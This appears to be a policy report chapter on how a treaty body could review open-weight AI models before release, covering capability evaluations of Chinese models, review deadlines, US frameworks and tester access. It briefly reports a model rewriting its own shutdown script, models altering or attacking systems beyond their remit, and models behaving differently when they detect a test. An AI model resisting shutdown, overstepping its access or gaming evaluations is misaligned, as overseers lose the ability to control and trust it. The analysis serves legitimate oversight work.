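The American and British institutes have published detailed evaluations of several Chinese open models. In most cases, people could already download the weights.

| Model | Weights published | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind leading American models overall |
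| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, but well behind the leading American models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 8 December 2026 | Comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

CAISI combines results from many tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

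p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50 per cent chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

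A combined score helps track progress, but it can hide the ability that matters most to a release decision. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 in every field tested, particularly cybersecurity and mathematics. Another model could have a similar average but be much better at one dangerous task, so a review body would need separate verdicts for biology and cybersecurity.

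The DeepSeek evaluation also shows why reviewers need tests that developers have not seen. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection, which included private tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96 per cent. On a private test of converting software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

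Developers currently want high scores to attract customers. If a high score in a dangerous field could block a release, they would have a reason to want a low one. A review body would therefore need to repeat a developer's tests in biology or cybersecurity before treating low scores as reassuring.

Kimi K3 came closest to being reviewed before its weights were published. Moonshot AI offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before that deadline. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from one set of 41 tasks.

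Each of those tasks asked the model to turn a known flaw in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run any code it chose on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models gained it in an average of 20 tasks. Earlier in July, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on the same benchmark. A difference of a few points between two test runs should not decide whether a developer may publish.

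The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because the simulation has no defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

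These results became public before the planned weight release, but no rule required Moonshot to wait for them or change its plans. Testing through a hosted service also did not show what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the weights. A treaty review would need the fuller access that CAISI had to GLM-5.2, rather than the limited access it had to Kimi K3 at the time.

Open models have since improved sharply. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Five months after the American government restricted access to Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests. The finding covers only cyberattacks, and neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks. The finding also came too late to inform the decision to publish the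 weights, which Moonshot had released in November.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking the release of another does little to protect anyone and deprives other users of its benefits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions in proportion to the danger.

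But the result depends on which models are used for comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI organisations have no shared baseline and often compare their models with those of competitors. During OpenAI's study, the baseline changed within weeks. SecureBio had found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with its modified model. Releasing gpt-oss now seemed to add less risk, although the model itself was no safer.

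Comparing each new model with the best open model already released could let danger grow without limit. Suppose the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biology, and a review body allows any new model that scores no more than 5 points higher. The first new model can score 45 and the next 50. After six such releases, the best open model scores 70, although every developer obeyed the rule. If a reviewer mistakenly clears a dangerous model, that model also raises the baseline, which makes the next dangerous model easier to approve.

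*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects it as a basis for open releases. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. To stop the slide, the body in the example could also refuse any model above 60. It would then clear four releases and refuse the fifth.

A treaty could also fix the baseline as the open models available on the day it took effect. Reviewers would compare every new model with those, so that one release could not make the next look harmless by comparison. The baseline should probably exclude closed models. OpenAI used o3 to represent what attackers could already do by getting round a closed model's safeguards, but a company can still improve those safeguards or withdraw the model.

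Countries may also become better at resisting attacks, for example by repairing vulnerable software or detecting outbreaks sooner. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that such improvements can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. A review body could raise its limits in response, but it should ask for evidence that the defences work. It should not rely on how long a capability has been available, because people may not have built any protection against it in that time.

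### Matching the published file to the tested one

Open weights have an advantage for enforcement because anyone can compare the published files with the tested ones. Customers of a closed service cannot easily tell whether the company is running the model that outsiders tested.

The comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Reviewers would publish the hashes of the files they tested along with the verdict. Anyone who downloaded the model could repeat the calculation on an ordinary computer, without special access or having to trust the developer.

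OpenAI's study would have failed this check because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, though they said its abilities were similar to those of the final one. They found the modified version one point ahead of o3 on practical laboratory knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that o3 was 1.2 points ahead on the same subject. The model card used the release version, which may explain the difference. Both gaps are too small to matter much, but a developer could make bigger changes after an early test, so the final files should go through at least a shortened review.

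Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory, and each compressed version needs its own hash. CAISI tested the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai appeared to offer its users, and checked that the compression had not noticeably reduced the model's performance. A developer that planned to publish several versions would have to submit them all, but the reviewers could test one fully and run brief checks on the rest.

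A matching hash shows only that the files are the same, not whether the verdict was right. It also cannot identify a derivative model, because even harmless fine-tuning changes the files.

### What testing can miss

A test with few attempts can miss an ability by chance. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 per cent, it had a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten, and the institutes would then have reported that it could not complete the attack.

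More attempts reduce this uncertainty and are often cheap. Testers need 299 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. AISI estimated that one full attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 299 attempts would cost about $14,000 and $360 respectively.

Repeating a test does not help if the testers use the model badly. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its refusals. OpenAI says its cyber scores for gpt-oss are probably lower bounds, since better supporting software could raise them considerably.

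Software that makes a model more capable may appear only after the model's release. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which a program that divided work among several copies of a model improved the model's results at hacking. People can add such tools to weights they downloaded years earlier. A review body could repeat its tests when an important new method appeared and warn governments if an old model had become more dangerous, but it could not withdraw the model. It would therefore have to refuse some models that scored a little below the danger level. The size of that margin would be a matter of judgement, because nobody can measure the effect of tools that do not yet exist.

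Tests also become less useful as models improve. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into it in every completed run. Once the strongest models solve every test, testers can no longer tell which of them is more dangerous. A review body would have to keep building harder tests, though a training cap might delay the need for them.

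Some hidden behaviour may never appear in an ordinary test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that standard evaluations may miss. Models may also perform differently when they detect a test.

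## How long a review may take and what happens when time runs out

A longer review would catch some of what a short one misses, but a developer waiting to publish needs to know when the review will end. No known draft treaty sets a deadline for reviewing a release. The United States has come closest, with a voluntary scheme that gives officials up to 30 days with an advanced model. President Trump had earlier refused to sign a nearly identical plan that allowed 90 days.

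### Starting and stopping the clock

A 30-day limit could allow four weeks of testing or much less, depending on when the count begins. If it begins when the first files arrive, a developer can leave out the software needed to run the model, and the reviewers may lose a week asking for it. If it begins only when the reviewers call the submission complete, the reviewers can delay the start by asking for one more document. A treaty could prevent both problems with a fixed list of what developers must submit and a few days for reviewers to report anything missing. If they reported nothing, the 30 days would count from the day the files arrived.

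The review period should pause while the developer is answering a question, and restart from the beginning if the developer changes the weights. It should not pause because the review body is short of staff or chips. Otherwise, governments could delay any model by underfunding the body.

If reviewers judge a model's marginal risk against the best open models available, they should use those available on the date the review starts. Otherwise a developer with a borderline model could gain from a slow review, because new releases by rivals would make its model look less risky.

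### When silence counts as an answer

MIRI's draft treaty already has a rule of this kind for training. Inspectors must approve each declared run in writing, so the developer cannot begin if they don't respond. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some American officials had compared their plans for AI to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA lets a company start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

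If a model is approved automatically when the deadline passes, reviewers have to finish on time, and a developer gains by being slow to help them. Reviewers who are still unsure on the last day may refuse a model just to prevent its automatic approval. If the model is automatically refused instead, the developer has every reason to cooperate, but the reviewers lose little by taking too long. A government that wanted to block a rival's model could then keep its own testers away until time ran out, without having to vote against the model.

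The models still under review at the deadline will probably include more than their share of dangerous ones, because a clearly harmless model takes less time to assess than one near a danger level. Suppose developers submit 100 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones, and reviewers run out of time on 10 of the harmless models and 3 of the dangerous ones. Dangerous models make up less than 5% of the submissions but almost a quarter of the unfinished reviews. Automatically approving the unfinished models would release three dangerous ones, while automatically refusing them would hold back ten harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever difficult cases take longer.

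If the deadline passes after reviewers have found something worrying, refusal is the better default, because a release can't be reversed. If they have found nothing, automatic approval is easier to justify and prevents them from blocking a release by delaying. Even when a hold is justified, reviewers should give a decision with reasons by a fixed date. Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 US Supreme Court ruling on film censorship, required censors to decide quickly, so an American court would probably strike down a law that let officials block publication indefinitely by not responding.

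### The American thirty days

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model still under development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests. A developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

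The 30 days therefore end with a release to selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not say how long those partners would have the model before the public did. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in the law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to allow for the extra time in their release plans and warn customers of possible delays.

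The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". When the agencies' period of access ends, the developer may release the model whatever the testers have found. Because the agencies have no power to approve or reject a model, the order doesn't need a rule on whether their failure to respond counts as approval or refusal.

The draft that Trump rejected in May has the same disclaimer and almost the same wording throughout. The text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gives the government up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that companies were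 already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory.

Companies and officials had already been arguing about how long a review should last. Some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported. The Associated Press report *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) noted that 30 days was less than some in the industry had expected.

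The 90-day draft could also prevent a company that had shared a model with American officials from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests, an industry source told Axios. If two governments each took 30 days, one after the other, the developer would wait 60 days. A joint international review would need only one waiting period, which might appeal even to developers who want to release quickly.

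Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials finished the framework on time and presented it to leading companies on 4 August. They do not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. If so, each day of review would both delay the launch and limit the engineers' use of the model.

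Companies may not feel free to skip the review. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives consider it risky to do so, especially if a safety problem emerges later. OpenAI delayed its latest group of tools while the administration was still finishing the framework. Levi and colleagues add that companies that decline review may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further and give the government power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

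### The exemption for open weights

The August framework covers only closed models, and Ramkumar reports that open models made by American companies are exempt. According to Axios, the text also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Chinese developers were unlikely to take part, because the scheme relies on companies that want Washington's goodwill. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

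The White House did not explain the exemption when reporters learned of it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two motives. A safety review might achieve little, because anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. The exemption might also encourage American companies to publish more models and compete with China's, an aim that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had endorsed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were defending open models against export controls and other restrictions that some officials had suggested for Chinese ones.

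The argument about safeguards does not apply to a review that removes the model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distillation. But a company can at least close its fine-tuning service.

MacCarthy is more persuasive about Meta. The company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another firm's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake had given the model internet access. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the exemption would excuse that model from review because of this plan. The American scheme thus provides time to test only those releases that a company can still withdraw, which excludes open-weight models.

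Some open-weight developers complained to Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-model companies. MacCarthy also thinks it wastes bargaining power, since China would have more reason to agree to joint rules if every model had to meet American safety requirements to enter the American market. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

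### Eleven days for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI left time for a review although no rule required it. The company announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). People could use the hosted model in the meantime. The British and American institutes published the results of their partial tests on the seventh day, which left Moonshot four days to reconsider releasing the weights.

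Reviewers who had the weights could have done more in the same time. A week of fine-tuning on 16 H100s would have left four days to test the result. On 160 H100s, the same fine-tuning would have taken about 17 hours.

The dates of other evaluations give a rough idea of how long testing takes. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 22 days after the weights came out. That interval includes any time spent on writing and approval, so the testing itself may have been shorter.

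On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone its open-weight model, due the following week, to run more safety tests, but he gave no new date. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, 25 days after the announcement. A company that sets its own timetable can extend it whenever a result looks odd, which a review body with a fixed deadline could not do.

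| Period | Length | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from announcement to weights | 11 days | Partial tests by two institutes |
| Review period that some American companies preferred | About 14 days | Government testing before release |
| GLM-5.2, from weights to CAISI's results | 22 days | Tests with refusals left in place |
| gpt-oss, from postponement to publication | 25 days | Further tests by the developer |
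| June order | Up to 30 days | Government access before trusted partners |
| May draft | Up to 90 days | The same |

During these periods, no outside body fine-tuned a model for both biology and cyberattacks, repeated its tests and wrote a reasoned verdict. Thirty days might be enough if the reviewers had prepared beforehand, but nobody has tried it.

DeepSeek has set conditions for releasing model weights instead of a fixed review period. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy for managing severe risks, which treats offering a hosted service and releasing weights as separate decisions. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will test each model it plans to publish, leaving out the filters that protect its hosted service. It will then rate the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss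 of control.

DeepSeek gives a model its lowest rating, L1, if it is weaker than the best existing open model in an area, and can release it under standard procedures. A model rated L2 equals or beats the best open model but is weaker than the leading closed ones, and it needs extra risk analysis, safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee. A model rated L3 matches or exceeds the leading closed models, and DeepSeek will publish its weights only if it can document a safety margin below its red lines. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company may otherwise pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

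The reported terms set no deadline for DeepSeek's committee, so the company can decide as slowly or as quickly as it likes. The committee has seven or more members from departments such as management, safety, legal affairs and product, and outside experts are invited when necessary, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Only DeepSeek's own staff need to be satisfied. The same article raises doubts about whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

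### What a month costs

Developers object to delay because AI models become outdated quickly. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If only open models had to wait, a 30-day review would lengthen that gap by about 14 to 25 percent, and a 90-day review by about 43 to 75 percent.

The falling cost of training gives another measure. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after t days a rival can match a model with a fraction

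3^(−t/365)

of the original compute. That is 91 per cent after 30 days and 76 per cent after 90. A month's wait gives away a small advantage, while three months' wait gives away a quarter of the training bill.

Much of this loss depends on whether competitors also have to wait. If every developer of open models covered by the treaty waits a month, none falls behind another, but they would all lose ground to competitors in countries outside the treaty and to companies that offer only closed models. Users everywhere would get each open model later. New models could still arrive as often, because developers can train the next model while reviewers test the last one, but only if the review body can test models as fast as developers submit them.

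A late release can also lose customers. Sharma thinks governments that use Chinese open models can still switch suppliers fairly easily, and that the promise of a supplier's next version keeps them with it. But a developer can earn money from paid access before it publishes the weights. Sharma notes that Moonshot's revenue from such access has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3 came out. The free weights may have attracted some of those customers, so the increase does not show that a developer could publish later without losing revenue.

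Leading companies sometimes accept longer delays for their own reasons. According to 刘, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. A small company that depends on one model would find a two-month delay harder to survive.

The partial tests of Kimi K3 show that reviewers have good reason to complain about short access. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days on METR's proposals also ruled out slower experiments. A short deadline does more harm in some subjects than in others. Testers with enough chips can run hundreds of simulated cyberattacks at once. But to learn whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, they have to recruit beginners and watch them do it, which more chips will not speed up. A treaty could reasonably allow more time for testing biological risks than for testing cyberattacks.

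### Ways to shorten the wait

Reviewers can do much of their preparation before the review period begins. If the review body learned of larger training runs when developers declared them under MIRI's draft, it would usually have several weeks to install the developer's software, choose its tests and practise on an unfinished version of the model. The American order also lets developers approach the government while a model is still in development. The final weights would still need a shortened review, which might take only days if the finished model behaved much like the practice version.

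Hosting a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did, lets customers use it while reviewers work, and the company can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. The review body would need private access to the weights from the first day of hosting, because the safeguards on the public service can make some behaviour harder to detect. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent with them. A reviewer who made ten attempts would have a 28 per cent chance of never seeing this behaviour with the safeguards, and a chance below 1 per cent without them. Small developers without the chips to run a public service would need another company to host their models, or would have to wait without that income.

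The most promising way to save time is to screen every model briefly and review at length only those that cause concern. The European Commission reviews company mergers this way. It normally has 25 working days for a first examination and, if it has serious doubts, another 90. If it misses a deadline, the merger counts as approved. For AI models, suppose screening takes 14 days and settles 80 per cent of cases, while the rest need another 60 days. The average wait would be 26 days, compared with 74 if every model went through both stages.

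The screening would have to include at least some fine-tuning, or it would pass models whose refusals hid their abilities. DeepSeek's ratings show how reviewers might sort results by area, so that a model with modest overall scores could still get a full review for biology. But its L1 rating would be a poor rule for clearing models, because the baseline it relies on changes. The review body should set fixed scores that trigger the longer stage. Otherwise, reviewers who were short of time could send every difficult model there to postpone a decision. If the body had not responded by the end of the screening, the model could count as approved. A model in the longer stage would stay unpublished until the body gave its reasons.

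If a model fails the screening, its developer could release some abilities before others. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, did this with its M4 model. During testing, M4 broke published encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the general release and said it would offer them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions.

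Under a treaty, defenders in other countries would need the same early access, because the weaknesses M4 found may affect their systems too. They could use the model through a monitored service rather than receive the weights, since one leaked copy would end the staged release.

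## Who may see the model and the test results

Restricting testers' access to an open-weight model's weights during review is useful even though the developer plans to publish them, because the model may not pass. If the review body refuses it, any leaked copy becomes a release that nobody approved. Even after the weights are published, the training data, the training methods and the reviewers' test questions stay private.

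### What needs protecting

| Information | Harm if it leaks | How long it needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted weights | Anyone could run a model that reviewers may refuse | Until publication, or indefinitely after a refusal |
| Versions that reviewers have fine-tuned | Attackers would get a model that experts had already made more dangerous | Until the reviewers delete them |
| Training data and methods | Competitors could copy them | As long as they are valuable |
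| Release date and early test scores | Competitors could time their own launches or cut prices | Until the launch |
| Test questions | Developers could train a model to pass or fail them | As long as reviewers use them |
| Findings about how the model could do harm | Attackers could follow them | Until defences exist, which may be never |

Reviewers would create the fine-tuned versions themselves. If the model passes, a leak of the modified version would mainly save an attacker some work. If the model fails, the modified version is the most dangerous file the review body holds, and the treaty should require the body to delete it once any appeal is over.

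A leak of training methods would harm more than the developer, because the spread of more efficient methods would weaken the training cap.

Governments could also misuse early access. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the company withheld it from the public over cybersecurity concerns. A government with early access to a strong open model could spend the review period looking for flaws in other countries' software. Defenders could use the same model to look for flaws once the weights were public, but by then the government might already have exploited the ones it found.

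A government that secretly kept a copy of the model would have a head start until the model was published, and would keep it indefinitely if publication were refused. It would therefore have a reason to vote against publication.

### Washington and the British testers

In September 2026 the American government tried to keep an ally's testers away from new American models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the administration was already dictating which private companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

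In September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

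The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" and added that the developers were American companies.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute AISI. It said only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to widen access quickly. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

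The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its position on British testing of AI models. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered its questions.

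Neither government is known to have published a document setting out the September request or its withdrawal. Butcher describes the request as an order, and a company that needs Washington's goodwill may treat it as one. AISI had no right to the models, since developers had always shared them voluntarily. A treaty could give the review body a legal right of access that no single government could suspend.

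The official explanation concerned who should see the model first and did not accuse AISI of leaking anything. Wanting time to repair one's own systems is reasonable, but every other government has the same interest, and no joint review could begin if each insisted on going first. The review body would have to give any warnings to all Parties' defenders at the same time, so the United States would lose the first look it asked for in September.

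### Testers from rival countries

If the United States hesitated to share models with Britain, one of its closest intelligence partners, it would hesitate far more to share them with a body that employed Chinese testers. China would have the same worry about American testers. China has more leading open models to submit, so it would probably have to accept foreign testers more often than the United States would.

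The IAEA has long had to send inspectors to countries that distrust the inspectors' governments. Under its model agreement of 1972, a government can object to an inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If a government's repeated objections hinder inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board. Inspectors can also be asked to study especially sensitive plant designs on the government's premises, so that no copy leaves the country.

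China could use similar rules to bar American testers from a Chinese model and require the testing to be done in a data centre in China. The reviewers would then have to trust machines under Chinese control. Reviewers would also be hard to recruit, because much of the relevant expertise is in the United States, Britain and China.

A review body should employ its testers directly. The UN Special Commission, which looked for banned weapons in Iraq during the 1990s, relied heavily on experts lent by governments. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN replaced the commission later that year with a body that employed its inspectors directly. A review body could also bar its testers from working for a national intelligence service or an AI developer for some years after they leave.

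Direct employment would not protect the files from hackers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. If Irving is right, sending a model to a well-defended review body adds less risk than a developer might fear, since foreign spies may be able to steal it from the developer anyway. But a review body that kept every submitted model in one place would give spies a single target. It could reduce that risk by testing each model in a separate facility and deleting its copy after the verdict.

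### Existing terms for access and publication

Several existing or proposed schemes let outsiders see confidential material. They differ in who has access and who controls publication.

| Scheme | Who examines the model or material | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary US framework | American agencies, partly through classified tests | The US government |
| Article XIII of MIRI's draft | Officials of the technical body | The technical body, which may give Parties summaries |
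| IAEA safeguards | The agency's inspectors | The agency's board, with the consent of the states concerned |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR staff | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Four outside organisations | The assessors, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |

Classified tests are hard to train a model to pass, but the developer cannot check whether the questions were fair. Another government has no reason to accept a score from a test it is not allowed to read. Under a treaty, reviewers from several countries would have to agree on the questions, including some about weapons that governments prefer not to discuss with each other.

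Under Article XIII, Parties could receive summaries of the results but would have no access to each other's models. This would limit the head start that a government could gain from a review. But Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently, because neither would simply trust the other. An American official with only a summary of a Chinese model's results would have to trust the technical body's staff. Scher and colleagues list the possibility that verification leaks sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

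The IAEA's model agreement is stricter about outsiders. The agency may not pass on what it learns to any other government, organisation or person. Its board may see particular details, and so may staff who need them for their work. The agency can publish summaries about a country's nuclear material only if the board and the states directly concerned agree. If the review body copied that last rule exactly, a developer's government could stop it from explaining a refusal, or from warning the public about a model it had cleared by mistake.

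The newest arrangements are private. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would see the material and publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. The company also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the developer they assess.

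Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto what the six evaluators published, though it can still require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

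METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. This matters because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

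A release review should need fewer redactions than METR's study, which looked at how a company does research, something competitors would like to know. A release review mostly concerns what one model can do, and competitors can measure that themselves once the weights are public.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A public body could hardly accept such terms, because a developer could use the agreed scope to keep reviewers away from a model's most dangerous ability, and a delay could hold back a warning until after the weights were released.

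A treaty would have to write most of its own rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A simple rule for redactions would let the developer propose them and the review body decide. The body would then state publicly how much it had removed and whether its verdict depended on the removed material.

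### Testing inside sealed hardware

Some of these disputes would disappear if reviewers could test a model without holding a copy of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses doing this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the computer's owner from looking inside. Nvidia offers this on some AI chips under the name "confidential computing".

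1. The developer and the reviewers agree on a test program and on exactly which results may leave the machine. Both sides read the program's code and calculate its hash.
2. The machine loads the program into protected memory. The hardware then calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. If they are correct, the developer sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the reviewers send the key to their encrypted questions.
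4. The program tests the model, fine-tunes it and tests it again, all inside the protected memory.
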